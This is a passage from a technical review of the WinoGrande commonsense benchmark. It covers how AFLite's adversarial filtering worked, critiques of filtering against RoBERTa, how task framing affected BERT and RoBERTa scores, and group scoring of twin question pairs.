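R(S) = Σ_i p(i), where p(i) = (1/|S|) · (average of f_T(i) over all T that contain i)

Le Bras and colleagues call p(i) the predictability score. AFLite computes the same score without the constant 1/|S|, using 64 random splits instead of all possible ones. If classifiers get four held-out questions right 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time, the representation bias is the average, 75%, and the first two questions contribute two thirds of it.

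The new formula assigns each question its share of the bias, which the algorithm uses to choose which questions to delete. This is more valuable than the benefit the paper presents, avoiding a sum with exponentially many terms, because a few dozen random splits would also give a decent estimate of the original average.

Finding the best subset is still infeasible, because the number of ways to choose 12,282 questions out of 47,000 has more than 11,000 digits. AFLite therefore uses a greedy method, deleting the questions with the largest shares, recomputing the shares and repeating. Each deletion removes one question's share from the sum and also changes the training data for all the others. AFLite accounts for the change in training data only on the next pass, after 500 questions have gone. Le Bras and colleagues considered retraining without some questions before deciding whether to delete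 them, but found that the version requiring less computation worked well enough. They also described a variant that deletes questions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to go, but left the comparison for later work.

The 12,282 questions that AFLite kept are not guaranteed to be close to the best possible choice. AFLite also never restores a question, even if the pattern that led to its removal has since disappeared. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent filter that does restore some of what it deletes. The filter deletes pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, until a simple classifier does little better than guessing. It then goes through the deleted pairs and restores each one that does not push the classifier's performance back over the limit.

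### What the deleted questions look like

In one pair that AFLite flagged, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting (the balls) or dull (the blocks). In another, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is weak (William) or strong (Jason).

The two pairs are about different subjects, but one rule solves both. Each sentence presents one candidate favorably and the other unfavorably. The balls are loved while the blocks are ignored, and Jason is good at climbing while William is not. The special word is also favorable or unfavorable, and the answer is the candidate that matches it. A program could apply this rule using a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, without any information about monkeys or climbing. The rule doesn't work for the trophy and the suitcase, because neither "big" nor "small" is favorable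 there.

The twin design doesn't remove this clue, because the clue is in the special word and changes sides along with the answer. Counting which words go with which answers wouldn't help either, because the pattern lies in the relation between two parts of a sentence. Across the collection, "exciting" favors the candidate already praised in the sentence, whether that candidate comes first or second.

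The rule has some basis in common sense, since people do ignore dull things and weak climbers do choose easy walls. It is debatable whether such questions should be deleted. The argument for deleting them is that a test full of them would mostly measure one small skill.

The items the filter deleted from SNLI are cruder. Le Bras and colleagues list one in which "A man smiles" follows from a sentence about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand. In another, a sentence about a dog catching a treat supposedly contradicts one about a cat not catching a treat. The items the filter kept require a little more thought, such as recognizing that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having a food fight.

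People worked out the pattern in the monkey pair by reading the deleted questions afterward. AFLite supplies only a score, and the numbers in an embedding have no labels. Namjoo and colleagues object to this opacity and built their own filter on six features that anyone can check, including the number of negations, the number of words and the frequency of hedging words like "may". Their filter can find only the kinds of artifact its designers thought of. AFLite can find unanticipated artifacts, though it doesn't show what they are, so it was the more sensible choice for questions whose artifacts nobody knew in advance.

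AFLite also treats twins as unrelated questions. If only one twin lands in a training sample, the classifier learns from a text nearly identical to the held-out twin but with the opposite answer. This should push its prediction for the held-out twin slightly the wrong way, so AFLite may underestimate how predictable complete pairs are, though the effect on any one question is probably small. Because AFLite often deleted only one twin, the filtered set contains roughly 4,100 complete pairs and 4,100 single questions, so about a third of its questions have no twin.

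## What the filtering changed and what it leaves open

Sakaguchi and colleagues' estimate that a third of the filtered questions have no twin is probably too low. Kocijan and colleagues did their own count and put the share at 56%. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) needed complete pairs for a stricter way of scoring and found twins for only 568 of the 1,267 development questions, leaving 55% without one. The two counts agree closely, so the filtered set probably has about 2,700 complete pairs instead of 4,100.

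The missing twins matter because only a complete pair exactly cancels the clues that both sentences share. When AFLite deletes only the twin that its classifiers found easy, a shared clue often points the wrong way in the remaining question. If this happens many times, models can use the reversed clue to predict the answer. Later passes of the filter should catch a strong pattern of this kind, but that safeguard is statistical, not exact. Elazar and colleagues found that models score higher on the unpaired questions.

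### The check on the embeddings

Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how well RoBERTa's embeddings separated questions whose answer is the first candidate from questions whose answer is the second. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most. They then drew a histogram of each group's positions along that direction and compared the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

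KL = Σ_x p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the share of the first group that falls in bin x of the histogram, and q(x) is the same share for the second group. The result is 0 if the histograms are identical and grows as they differ more.

For comparison, the group also shrank the collection in two other ways. One was random deletion. The other used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word appears in questions with a certain answer than it would by chance:

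PMI(w) = log( P(w and first candidate right) / ( P(w) · P(first candidate right) ) )

The PMI filter added up the PMI of the words in each twin, subtracted one total from the other, and kept only pairs with a small difference. Words that both twins share cancel out, so the difference depends mostly on the special words.

A KL divergence is hard to picture, so the last column below converts it into the share of questions that a single cutoff between the two histograms would sort correctly. The conversion assumes that both histograms are bell curves of equal width.

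| Version of the collection | KL divergence | Sorted correctly by one cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2.53 | 87% |
| After random deletion | 2.51 | 87% |
| After the PMI filter | 2.42 | 86% |
| After AFLite | 0.12 | 60% |

The random deletions show that AFLite's effect does not come from making the collection smaller. The PMI result shows that single-word statistics miss most of what separates the groups, which fits the pattern in the monkey and climbing pairs. Three other versions of the PMI filter did no better.

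The drop to 0.12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measurement uses the same embeddings as the filter. A position along a principal component is a weighted sum of the embedding's values, and AFLite's classifiers also base their predictions on weighted sums of those values, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. It shows that the algorithm worked as designed, but cannot show that the deleted signal was an artifact. RoBERTa's embeddings reflect whatever helped it answer the 5,000 questions it was fine-tuned on, and some of that may have been real knowledge.

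Some of the surviving questions also contain word associations. Sakaguchi and colleagues present two pairs that the filter kept. In one, Robert wakes at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the reader must say who had less (or more) time to get ready for school. A list of pleasant and unpleasant words would not help answer this. In the other, a child screams after a baby bottle and a toy fall. If the child was hungry, the bottle stops the crying, and if the child was full, the toy does. "Hungry" is associated with "bottle" much as "fast" is with "racecar", so the designers of the WSC might well have rejected this pair.

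### Training on the filtered questions alone

Sakaguchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that BERT and RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions. RoBERTa scored 74.7% on the same test after training on a slightly larger set of 10,234 questions from the full training set.

RoBERTa's failure is not very surprising. Each of AFLite's classifiers trained on 10,000 questions, and by the last pass they could reliably answer few of the questions they had not trained on. RoBERTa starts from similar embeddings and trains on 9,248 filtered questions, so its situation is nearly the same. BERT's failure is more informative because the filtering did not use BERT.

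The success with the full training set is harder to explain. All the test questions had survived the filter, yet training on the deleted questions helped RoBERTa answer them. If RoBERTa had learned only artifacts from the deleted questions, and the test contained none, the extra training would have been useless. So either RoBERTa also learned something from them that the test legitimately requires, or the test still contains artifacts that the linear classifiers could not use, or both. A network may also need easy questions before it can learn from the harder ones that the filter keeps.

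### Tests on other data

Le Bras and colleagues ran the wider tests that the WinoGrande paper lacked. Most of them used SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Filtering with RoBERTa's embeddings cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. When the researchers trained it on 92,000 random examples instead, it still scored 88.3% on the ordinary test, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop.

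They also filtered SNLI with two weaker models, BERT and an older network called ESIM. The ESIM they tested had better word embeddings than the one they filtered with.

| Who answered | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
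| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa was 4.5 points ahead of people on the original data but 15.2 points behind them on the data filtered with its own embeddings. Scores also fell on other datasets after filtering. RoBERTa dropped from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI, which resembles SNLI but draws on more kinds of text, and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The best model on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%.

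A lower score shows only that a test has become harder. To find out whether AFLite had removed artifacts, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 filtered SNLI examples and tested it on out-of-distribution data, which comes from other sources and is less likely to share SNLI's artifacts. They compared the result with training on all of SNLI and on 182,000 randomly chosen SNLI examples.

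The clearest gains came on HANS, which tests whether models wrongly label one sentence as following from another because it reuses the same words. HANS covers three versions of this mistake, in which the second sentence reuses scattered words, an unbroken string of words, or a complete clause or phrase from the first.

| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, scattered words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
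| HANS, unbroken string | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, clause or phrase | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| World and commonsense knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |

These large improvements came from a third of the data and are the best evidence that AFLite removes real shortcuts. RoBERTa still got more than half of the questions wrong in two of the three parts.

The gains did not extend to every test. On six others, the model trained on filtered data scored within three points of the one trained on all of SNLI, ahead on three and behind on three. Le Bras and colleagues say their results match or exceed the full model's, allowing for variation between runs. That is a little generous, because on sentences that test who did what to whom, the filtered version scored 69.9% against 72.6%, a difference larger than the variation they report. On the test of world and commonsense knowledge, which is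 closest to WinoGrande's subject, the model trained on a random third of the data did best.

Results were also mixed on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose examples people wrote to fool a particular model. After further training on that set, the model first trained on filtered SNLI led by 6.6 points in the first of three rounds, but by only 0.8 and 2.7 points in the others. With photographs, training on a filtered set worked better than training on a random set of the same size, but much worse than training on everything. On a set of difficult images, the best model scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% with the filtered 40% and 8.5% with a random 40%.

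### Whether the test is unfair to RoBERTa

The filter used embeddings from RoBERTa, which was also the best model that Sakaguchi and colleagues tested. Critics object that a set filtered against one model will be too hard for that model and for others like it. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes the extreme case of a test made up entirely of one model's mistakes. That model would score 0% however good it was, and a very similar model would also do badly. AFLite avoids this extreme because it relies on weak classifiers, but Bowman thinks it can still distort a model's absolute score by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill under test.

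Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that filtering can remove every question that requires a certain skill because the filter model already has that skill. The test then no longer covers the whole task. They also argue that filtering favors models that differ from the filter model, even if they are no better. A new model can outscore the filter model by making fewer mistakes or just by making different ones, since the questions that would expose those are no longer in the test. A developer could aim for different mistakes by avoiding all the text the filter model was trained on.

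Phang and colleagues tested the objection with 18 pretrained models. They used each model in turn to filter the test questions of four datasets, then scored fully trained versions of all 18 on each filtered set. They left out WinoGrande because they wanted data that no one had already filtered, but two of the four datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, consist of multiple-choice questions about common sense. For these two, they prepared each filter with 5,000 examples, as Sakaguchi's group had done.

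Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the original MultiNLI questions, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Every model except the weakest, which had no room to fall, also dropped in the ranking when its own pretrained version did the filtering, usually by several places. Filtering with a model therefore puts that model at an unfair disadvantage, on top of the general increase in difficulty.

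The ranking of the other models also depended on which model had done the filtering. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the strongest filters left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few questions can change a model's rank. On the two commonsense sets, most models stayed far above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher. WinoGrande is probably more like the commonsense sets, given its format and subject.

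The SNLI scores of Le Bras and colleagues show roughly how large the penalty is. When BERT replaced ESIM as the filter, BERT's score fell by 12.9 points, while ESIM's and RoBERTa's fell by 7.3 and 7.5. When RoBERTa replaced BERT, RoBERTa lost 8.8 points, BERT 4.8 and ESIM 2.3. In both cases, the model used as the filter lost roughly four to six points more than the others. If something similar happened with WinoGrande, RoBERTa's published score is a few points too low, which isn't enough to explain its whole gap with people.

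### Easy questions and faulty ones

Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove questions that are easy for legitimate reasons, since a classifier can succeed whether the embedding contains an artifact or the result of good reasoning. WinoGrande leaves out most of the questions that a 2019 model handled well, so it is a poor measure of how many everyday commonsense questions a model can answer.

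The filter may also keep too many questions that have no clear answer. Phang and colleagues compared the examples that filters kept and deleted from SNLI and MultiNLI, using the judgments of five crowd workers on each test example. Workers agreed strongly on the examples deleted in the first pass. They agreed less on the ones that remained, and less still when the filter used a stronger model. The remaining examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and scoring against a single right answer does not distinguish these cases.

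AFLite can keep a question because it is mislabeled. If a classifier has learned a valid pattern, it predicts the true answer, AFLite counts this as an error, and the question stays. Le Bras and colleagues found that AFLite deleted most of the points whose labels they had deliberately flipped in their artificial data, but those points also had giveaway features, which ordinary mislabeled questions may lack.

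The Estonian translators found faults in 5% of WinoGrande's test questions. AFLite kept about a quarter of the collection, so if every faulty question survived, the rate before filtering was 1.3%. If faulty questions were no more likely to survive than others, the rate before filtering was also 5%. Only a count of the faults among the deleted questions would show what the earlier rate was. Sakaguchi and colleagues tested people only on filtered questions, so it is also unknown whether filtering lowered the human score, as it did on SNLI.

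### The case for filtering anyway

Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that test designers cannot make future models ignore artifacts, so they have to remove the artifacts from the data. This is a good reason to filter, but it does not address the complaint about RoBERTa.

Le Bras and colleagues have a more direct reply in their results with ESIM, a much weaker model than RoBERTa that works differently. Filtering with ESIM still lowered RoBERTa's score on SNLI by 13.7 points, so much of what the filter deletes must be easy for many models, not just the one that supplied the embeddings. Elazar and colleagues, using a method that doesn't involve AFLite, also found fewer artifacts in WinoGrande than in the WSC, presumably, they thought, because of the filtering. They added that it was unclear how free of artifacts the filtered set is.

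*Adversarial NLI* was meant to challenge even models that did not exist yet. The writers of its last two rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on those rounds and that most of their 18 models scored at chance, so the difficulty carried over to other models.

*Pseudointelligence* (2023), a theoretical paper on evaluating language models, treats the filter model's quality as one of the main resources that determine how hard a filtered test can be. On this view, a test's difficulty depends on when it was built. Sakaguchi and colleagues accepted something similar in 2019 when they called for datasets that change as models improve. But researchers in 2025 were still using the questions that survived the filter in 2019.

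Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with several different models at once, which would spread the penalty among them but require more computation and still favor questions on which people disagree. They also advised against judging a filtered set's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. The WinoGrande paper's best-known result, the gap between RoBERTa and people, relies on such a score.

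## How BERT and RoBERTa answered, and what they scored

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande's test questions in 2019, 14.9 points below the crowd workers' 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues based much of their argument on this gap, though later models have scored higher. The meaning of RoBERTa's score depends on how the group got the model, which was trained to fill in missing words, to choose between two candidates.

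### From a sentence to a choice

Sakaguchi and colleagues turned each question into two complete texts, one for each candidate answer, and trained the model to score the more sensible text higher. They split each text where the blank had been and put a marker between the two parts. The trophy question becomes the following pair, with invented scores to show the arithmetic.

| Candidate | First part | Second part | Score |
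|---|---|---|---|
| trophy | The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy | is too large. | 2.1 |
| suitcase | The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the suitcase | is too large. | 0.4 |

In the WinoGrande paper's example, the candidate ends the first part. *Does the Objective Matter?* (Yordanov, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) describes the method with the candidate at the start of the second part. The difference probably matters little, because the model reads both parts together.

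Another marker, which stands for no word, opens each text. The large version of RoBERTa passes the text through 24 layers, and in each layer every token, including this marker, collects information from all the others. Token i gives token j the weight

w_ij = e^(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m e^(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two tokens, and the sum runs over every token m in the text. Words like "fit", "because" and "large" can therefore all influence the opening marker. After the last layer the marker has its own list of 1,024 numbers, h, and a small extra network turns this list into a single score:

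s = v · tanh(W h + b) + c

Training sets the values of v, W, b and c, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The model computes a score s₁ for the text with the first candidate and s₂ for the other text. The probability that the first candidate is right is then

P₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Scores of 2.1 and 0.4 give the trophy a probability of 85%, so the model answers "trophy". It gives no reasons and cannot decline to answer. The WinoGrande method divides the probability between two texts, whereas most classifiers built on BERT divide it among several labels for one text, as in the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models for fast decisions.

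Only the difference between the scores affects the answer. The two texts are identical except for the candidate, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. If "large" becomes "small", the difference has to change sign based on that one word for the model to be right. If the scores stayed at 2.1 and 0.4, the model would give the suitcase, now the right answer, a probability of only 15%.

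During training, the model adjusts all its weights to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gives the correct candidate. In the trophy example this penalty is 0.17 for "large" and 1.87 for "small", so the model learns much more from the sentence it got wrong. The sample command on Sakaguchi and colleagues' code page trains RoBERTa on the training questions three times in batches of 16, or about 7,600 adjustments.

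The opening marker is of little use before this training. Devlin and colleagues warn that its list of numbers does not represent a sentence meaningfully without fine-tuning, although BERT's pretraining did use the marker to judge whether one passage follows another. Yordanov and colleagues point out that RoBERTa's marker had no pretraining of its own. RoBERTa therefore cannot answer zero-shot by this method. It may have learned a good deal about trophies and suitcases in pretraining, but it has to learn from the training questions how to express that knowledge as a score.

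### The scores in 2019

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa with two older methods that had done well on the WSC. One was a web-search system by Ali Emami and colleagues, described in *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (2018). It breaks a sentence into search queries and looks for evidence for each candidate answer in the results.

The other was the combination of language models from Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*. These models also compare two completed sentences, but by their probability as ordinary text. Trinh and Le tried two ways of measuring it:

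- full score = P(the whole sentence with the candidate in place)
- partial score = P(the words after the candidate, given everything up to and including it)

The full score is lower when the candidate is an unexpected word at that point, before the model has read the rest of the sentence. The partial score measures only how likely "is too big" is after each candidate. On the WSC, one of their models answered 53.8% of the questions correctly with the full score and 56.4% with the partial one.

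| Method | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 49.4% | 49.6% |
| Combined language models of 2018 | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 65.8% | 64.9% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| People, majority of three | 94.1% | 94.0% |

A program that guesses on 1,767 questions will score between 47.7% and 52.3% about 95% of the time. Both older methods, including Trinh and Le's, fall inside that range, so neither did measurably better than guessing. This undercuts a conclusion Trinh and Le drew from the WSC. They had compared the two completed sentences word by word to see which words most affected the answer, and found the special word among the top two in 97 of 133 cases. They took this as a sign that their models had a good grasp of common sense.

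Trinh and Le's models were also unusually well suited to the WSC. They had built one of their training collections from the web documents that shared the most phrases with the test questions, without using the answers. Adding models trained on this collection raised their WSC score from 61.5% to 63.7%.

BERT and RoBERTa had trained on about 40,000 WinoGrande questions and the older methods had trained on none, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models.

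RoBERTa got about 369 of the test questions wrong, roughly three and a half times as many as the crowd workers, who missed 106. Guessing on a two-choice test already gives 50%, so percentage scores make weaker systems look better than they are. A program that could answer about 58% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 79.1%, and one that could answer about 30% would score 64.9%. Real models don't split questions so neatly into those they can answer and those they guess, but 58% and 30% give a better sense of the distance to the human score.

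### Models that saw only the words around the blank

Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa on shortened questions, which started two words before the blank and ran to the end. For the trophy question, the models saw only "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large". On the test questions, BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, about the same as guessing.

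This control rules out one explanation of the main results, that the models were matching each candidate with the words next to the blank. Such matching is enough to answer the questions about the racecar that "was going so fast" and the roof that needs repair. If many WinoGrande questions could be answered that way, the models would also have done well on the cut-down versions.

The control does not rule out clues in the full-length questions that link the end of a text to its beginning. In the question about Justin and Robert, the cut-down text would still contain "anxiety" and "nerves", but not the part that tells which man has anxiety, so a model could connect the two words and still not know whom to choose. Likewise, a model can use a favorable word to pick the candidate already described favorably only if it can see that description.

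The result is also less surprising because words near the blank rarely favor one person's name over another, and the crowd workers and AFLite had already removed many easy questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not report the same control for the WSC or for the questions AFLite deleted, so it is unclear which of these steps kept the scores at 50%.

### Models trained on an older set of pronoun questions

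The other control used the Definite Pronoun Resolution dataset (DPR), the easier set of pronoun questions on which Kocijan's group had fine-tuned BERT in May 2019. Thirty undergraduates wrote its 1,886 questions. In one, lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, and the word "predators" alone suggests the lions. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on DPR and then tested them on WinoGrande without further training.

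| Model, fine-tuned on DPR | Score on the WSC | Score on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| RoBERTa | 83.1% | 58.9% |

BERT fell to the level of guessing, and RoBERTa dropped 24 points, from 83% on the WSC to 58.9% on WinoGrande. Practice with questions in which a pronoun or blank has two possible meanings is therefore not enough to do well on WinoGrande. The drop also shows that RoBERTa's WSC score did not reflect a general skill that would carry over to any similar test. Something did carry over, since its WinoGrande score is still well above guessing.

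The crowd workers found the two kinds of question about equally easy, scoring 95.2% on DPR and 94.0% on WinoGrande. Training on WinoGrande and testing on DPR worked much better than the reverse. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande alone, RoBERTa scored 92.5% on DPR, slightly more than the 91.7% it reached after training on DPR. WinoGrande's training set is more than 20 times as large, which probably explains much of this result.

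Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that WinoGrande's questions are harder than the WSC's. That is true for these models, but the reason could be the filter as much as the knowledge the questions require. AFLite deleted the questions that were easy for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on fewer than 2,000 similar examples has probably learned many of the same easy patterns, so it would fail on a test that excludes them.

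BERT's two scores come from different methods as well as different tests. The 72.2% comes from Kocijan's group, whose own paper gives slightly different figures. That group had BERT predict the hidden pronoun, while the WinoGrande method scores whole sentences, so part of BERT's 21-point drop could come from the change of method. RoBERTa's drop is better evidence because both of its scores come from Sakaguchi and colleagues.

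### How the framing of the task changes the score

In 2020 two groups measured how much such choices matter. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examined the SuperGLUE version of the WSC, which asks whether a pronoun refers to one marked candidate, true or false. BERT had scored 64% on it, no better than always giving the more common answer, and RoBERTa later scored 89%. Most researchers credited better pretraining and extra training data, but RoBERTa's developers had also changed the task. They used a program to find the other possible candidates in the sentence, had the model choose among all of them, and filled the pronoun's place with the word predictor that RoBERTa already had from pretraining.

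Liu and colleagues moved from the SuperGLUE method to the RoBERTa method through six framings, changing one or two things at a time. They trained the model 60 times for each framing, with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The table gives the score that a quarter of the runs reached or exceeded. The WinoGrande runs used only 2,558 training questions.

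| Framing | RoBERTa, WSC | BERT, WSC | RoBERTa, WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, always the more common answer | 63.5% | 63.5% | 50.4% |
| SuperGLUE method: compare the pronoun with one candidate, true or false | 65.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Judge one completed sentence, true or false | 63.5% | 67.3% | 50.4% |
| The same, but pick the candidate with the highest score | 67.3% | 72.1% | 53.0% |
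| Also train on all of a question's candidates together | 78.1% | 70.2% | 53.9% |
| WinoGrande method: also make the candidates share one total probability | 82.0% | 68.3% | 53.1% |
| RoBERTa method: fill the gap with the pretrained word predictor | 86.5% | 76.9% | 67.5% |

Choosing among candidates, with no other improvement in training, raised the WSC score by 2 points for RoBERTa and 6 for BERT over the SuperGLUE method. A model that judges candidates one at a time may accept both or reject both, while a model that compares them only has to find the better one. Liu and colleagues think this gain has little to do with reasoning. The gain also amounts to only a few examples, since the validation set has 104 and each is worth about a point. On WinoGrande, choosing among candidates brought no gain over the SuperGLUE method.

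The other steps made a much larger difference for RoBERTa. Moving from the SuperGLUE method to the RoBERTa method raised RoBERTa's score by 21.1 points and BERT's by 10.5. This change in method accounts for much of the jump from 64% to 89% that had helped prompt WinoGrande. The model mattered too, since RoBERTa still scored almost 10 points higher than BERT when both used the RoBERTa method.

Reusing the pretrained word predictor also made RoBERTa's results steadier. The standard deviation across the 60 runs on the WSC was 2 points, compared with 7 for the WinoGrande method. This is probably because the word predictor has already learned from a large amount of text, while the scoring network on the opening marker starts from random numbers. BERT's scores improved with the word predictor but did not become steadier.

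A poor framing may prevent a model from using what it knows, so these results do not mean that a framing can supply common sense. RoBERTa's 65.4% under the SuperGLUE method is therefore as doubtful a measure of its knowledge as the higher score of 86.5%.

### The same comparison with the full training set

Three quarters of Liu and colleagues' runs with the WinoGrande method scored 53.1% or less on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues had published about 67% for the same method and amount of training data, but that was their best result from ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random starting point. The two groups' runs are also not directly comparable because they used different settings. For example, Liu and colleagues trained for at most 10, 20 or 40 passes through the training data, while Sakaguchi and colleagues used between 3 and 8.

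Yordanov and colleagues repeated the exercise with RoBERTa and the full training set. To compare four methods, they ran each 96 times with different settings, then 20 more times with the best settings. Each run either learned the task and scored about 70% or more, or stayed near 50%. The averages below exclude the runs that did not learn.

| Method | WinoGrande, development questions | WSC | Runs that learned, out of 96 |
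|---|---|---|---|
| Score two completed sentences (WinoGrande method) | 78.2% | 89.2% | 49 |
| Fill the gap with the pretrained word predictor | 76.3% | 89.6% | 54 |
| Compare the embeddings of the gap and each candidate | 77.4% | 90.2% | 56 |
| Use the attention weights between the gap and each candidate | 76.6% | 89.0% | 69 |

When trained on 40,000 questions, the four methods scored within two points of each other on WinoGrande, with the original method highest. The word predictor, which had led by more than 14 points in Liu and colleagues' runs, scored lowest. Both findings can be true if a head start from pretraining matters mostly when training questions are scarce, which is how Liu and colleagues interpreted their own result.

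The original method was still the least reliable. Even with its best settings, 2 of the 20 final runs failed to learn. The 18 successful runs averaged 78.2%, but if a failed run scores about 50%, the average over all 20 would be about 75.4%. The best single run in the search reached 80.0%, so the published score for the same model, method and data can differ by more than four points depending on whether researchers report the best run, the average of the successful runs or the average of all runs.

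### What this means for comparing published scores

Most of these objections don't affect RoBERTa's 14-point lead over BERT in the 2019 table. Both models used the same framing and training questions, and the successful RoBERTa runs in Yordanov and colleagues' final test had a standard deviation of only one point. BERT might have done somewhat better with a different method, but none of these studies tested that on WinoGrande. RoBERTa also scored about 15 points below people, a gap much larger than the differences between methods on the full training set.

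A difference of one or two points between two systems from this period means little unless both used the same framing and reported their runs the same way. Larger differences can also mislead when training data are scarce or the task is the SuperGLUE version of the WSC, where changing the framing alone moved RoBERTa from near the bottom to near the top of the published range.

WinoGrande avoids one of these problems by supplying two candidates with every question, so developers cannot gain an advantage by finding candidates themselves. Liu and colleagues recommended that designers of other tests do the same or forbid extra candidates. They also asked researchers to keep to one framing where possible and to say clearly when they use another.

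## Scoring both twins and deleting parts of the sentence

All the scores so far count each sentence separately, so a program that relies on clues the twins share still earns half the points. Elazar and colleagues changed the scoring so that such a program earns none. They also tested whether a model could answer questions with most of the words missing. They used the large version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande with the original method.

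### Counting pairs instead of sentences

The group score is the share of twin pairs in which a model answers both sentences correctly. Elazar and colleagues define it for any set of nearly identical test items and give each set the score of its worst item:

group score of pair i = min( f(x_i1), f(x_i2) )

Here x_i1 and x_i2 are the twins, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 1 only if both answers are right. The group score for a dataset is the average of this minimum over all the pairs.

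A program that guesses has a 50% chance on each twin, so it gets both right in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs. A program that always gives both twins the same answer gets one right in each pair, so it scores 50% when sentences count separately but has a group score of 0%, because the group score counts only pairs with both twins right.

Only 284 pairs in WinoGrande's development set are complete. RoBERTa answered 71.49% of their 568 sentences correctly, but it got both twins right in only 58.45% of the pairs. If s is the share of sentences and g the share of pairs, the rest follows:

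- pairs with one right answer = 2(s − g) = 26%
- pairs with no right answer = 1 − 2s + g = 15%

Twins always have different correct answers. In the 26% of pairs where RoBERTa got only one answer right, it therefore chose the same candidate both times, as if the special word made no difference. In the 15% where it got both wrong, it chose a different candidate for each twin.

| | Both right | One right | Neither right |
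|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, WinoGrande pairs | 58% | 26% | 15% |
| Program with the same sentence score and independent errors | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| Program that solves 43% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| RoBERTa, WSC pairs | 79% | 21% | 0% |

RoBERTa's errors clustered, so it got more pairs right than a program with independent errors would have. The third row fits its results closely. The fall from 71% to 58% is not in itself evidence of cheating, because guesses score lower when both answers must be right. RoBERTa behaved as if it could solve a little over two fifths of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

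On the WSC, it answered 89.71% of sentences and 79.41% of pairs correctly. In each of the 28 pairs it failed, it gave both twins the same answer and so got one right. If it had been guessing on those pairs, it would probably have missed both twins in about seven of them. Its remaining errors look like fixed preferences for one candidate, which scoring both twins is good at detecting.

Neither paper reports a group score for people on WinoGrande, but it must be at least 2s − 1, where s is their sentence score. The group score is lowest when no two errors fall in the same pair. If people scored 94% on the paired questions, as they did on the test set, they would get at least 88% of the pairs right.

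The group score also leaves out more than half of the development set. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all 1,267 questions, so it got about 84% of the unpaired ones right. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the unpaired questions are easier and may contain artifacts, which would fit a filter that often removed one twin and left a reversed clue in the other. The 78.3% score is not directly comparable with the group score of 58.45%. About seven points of the difference come from leaving out the unpaired questions, and the other 13 from requiring correct answers to both twins.

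Even under the stricter score, a program can get credit for both twins without understanding either, by connecting "racecar" with "fast" and "school bus" with "slow". To look for clues like these, Elazar and colleagues removed the parts of the sentence that a person would need to answer the question.

### Deleting the candidates or the main clause

Two baselines delete part of the text. The no-candidate baseline removes both candidates. The partial-sentence baseline splits the text at punctuation and at words like "because", "but" and "so", and keeps only the part that contains the pronoun. In both, the model still has to choose between the candidates, such as the trophy and the suitcase.

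| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Complete | The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large. |
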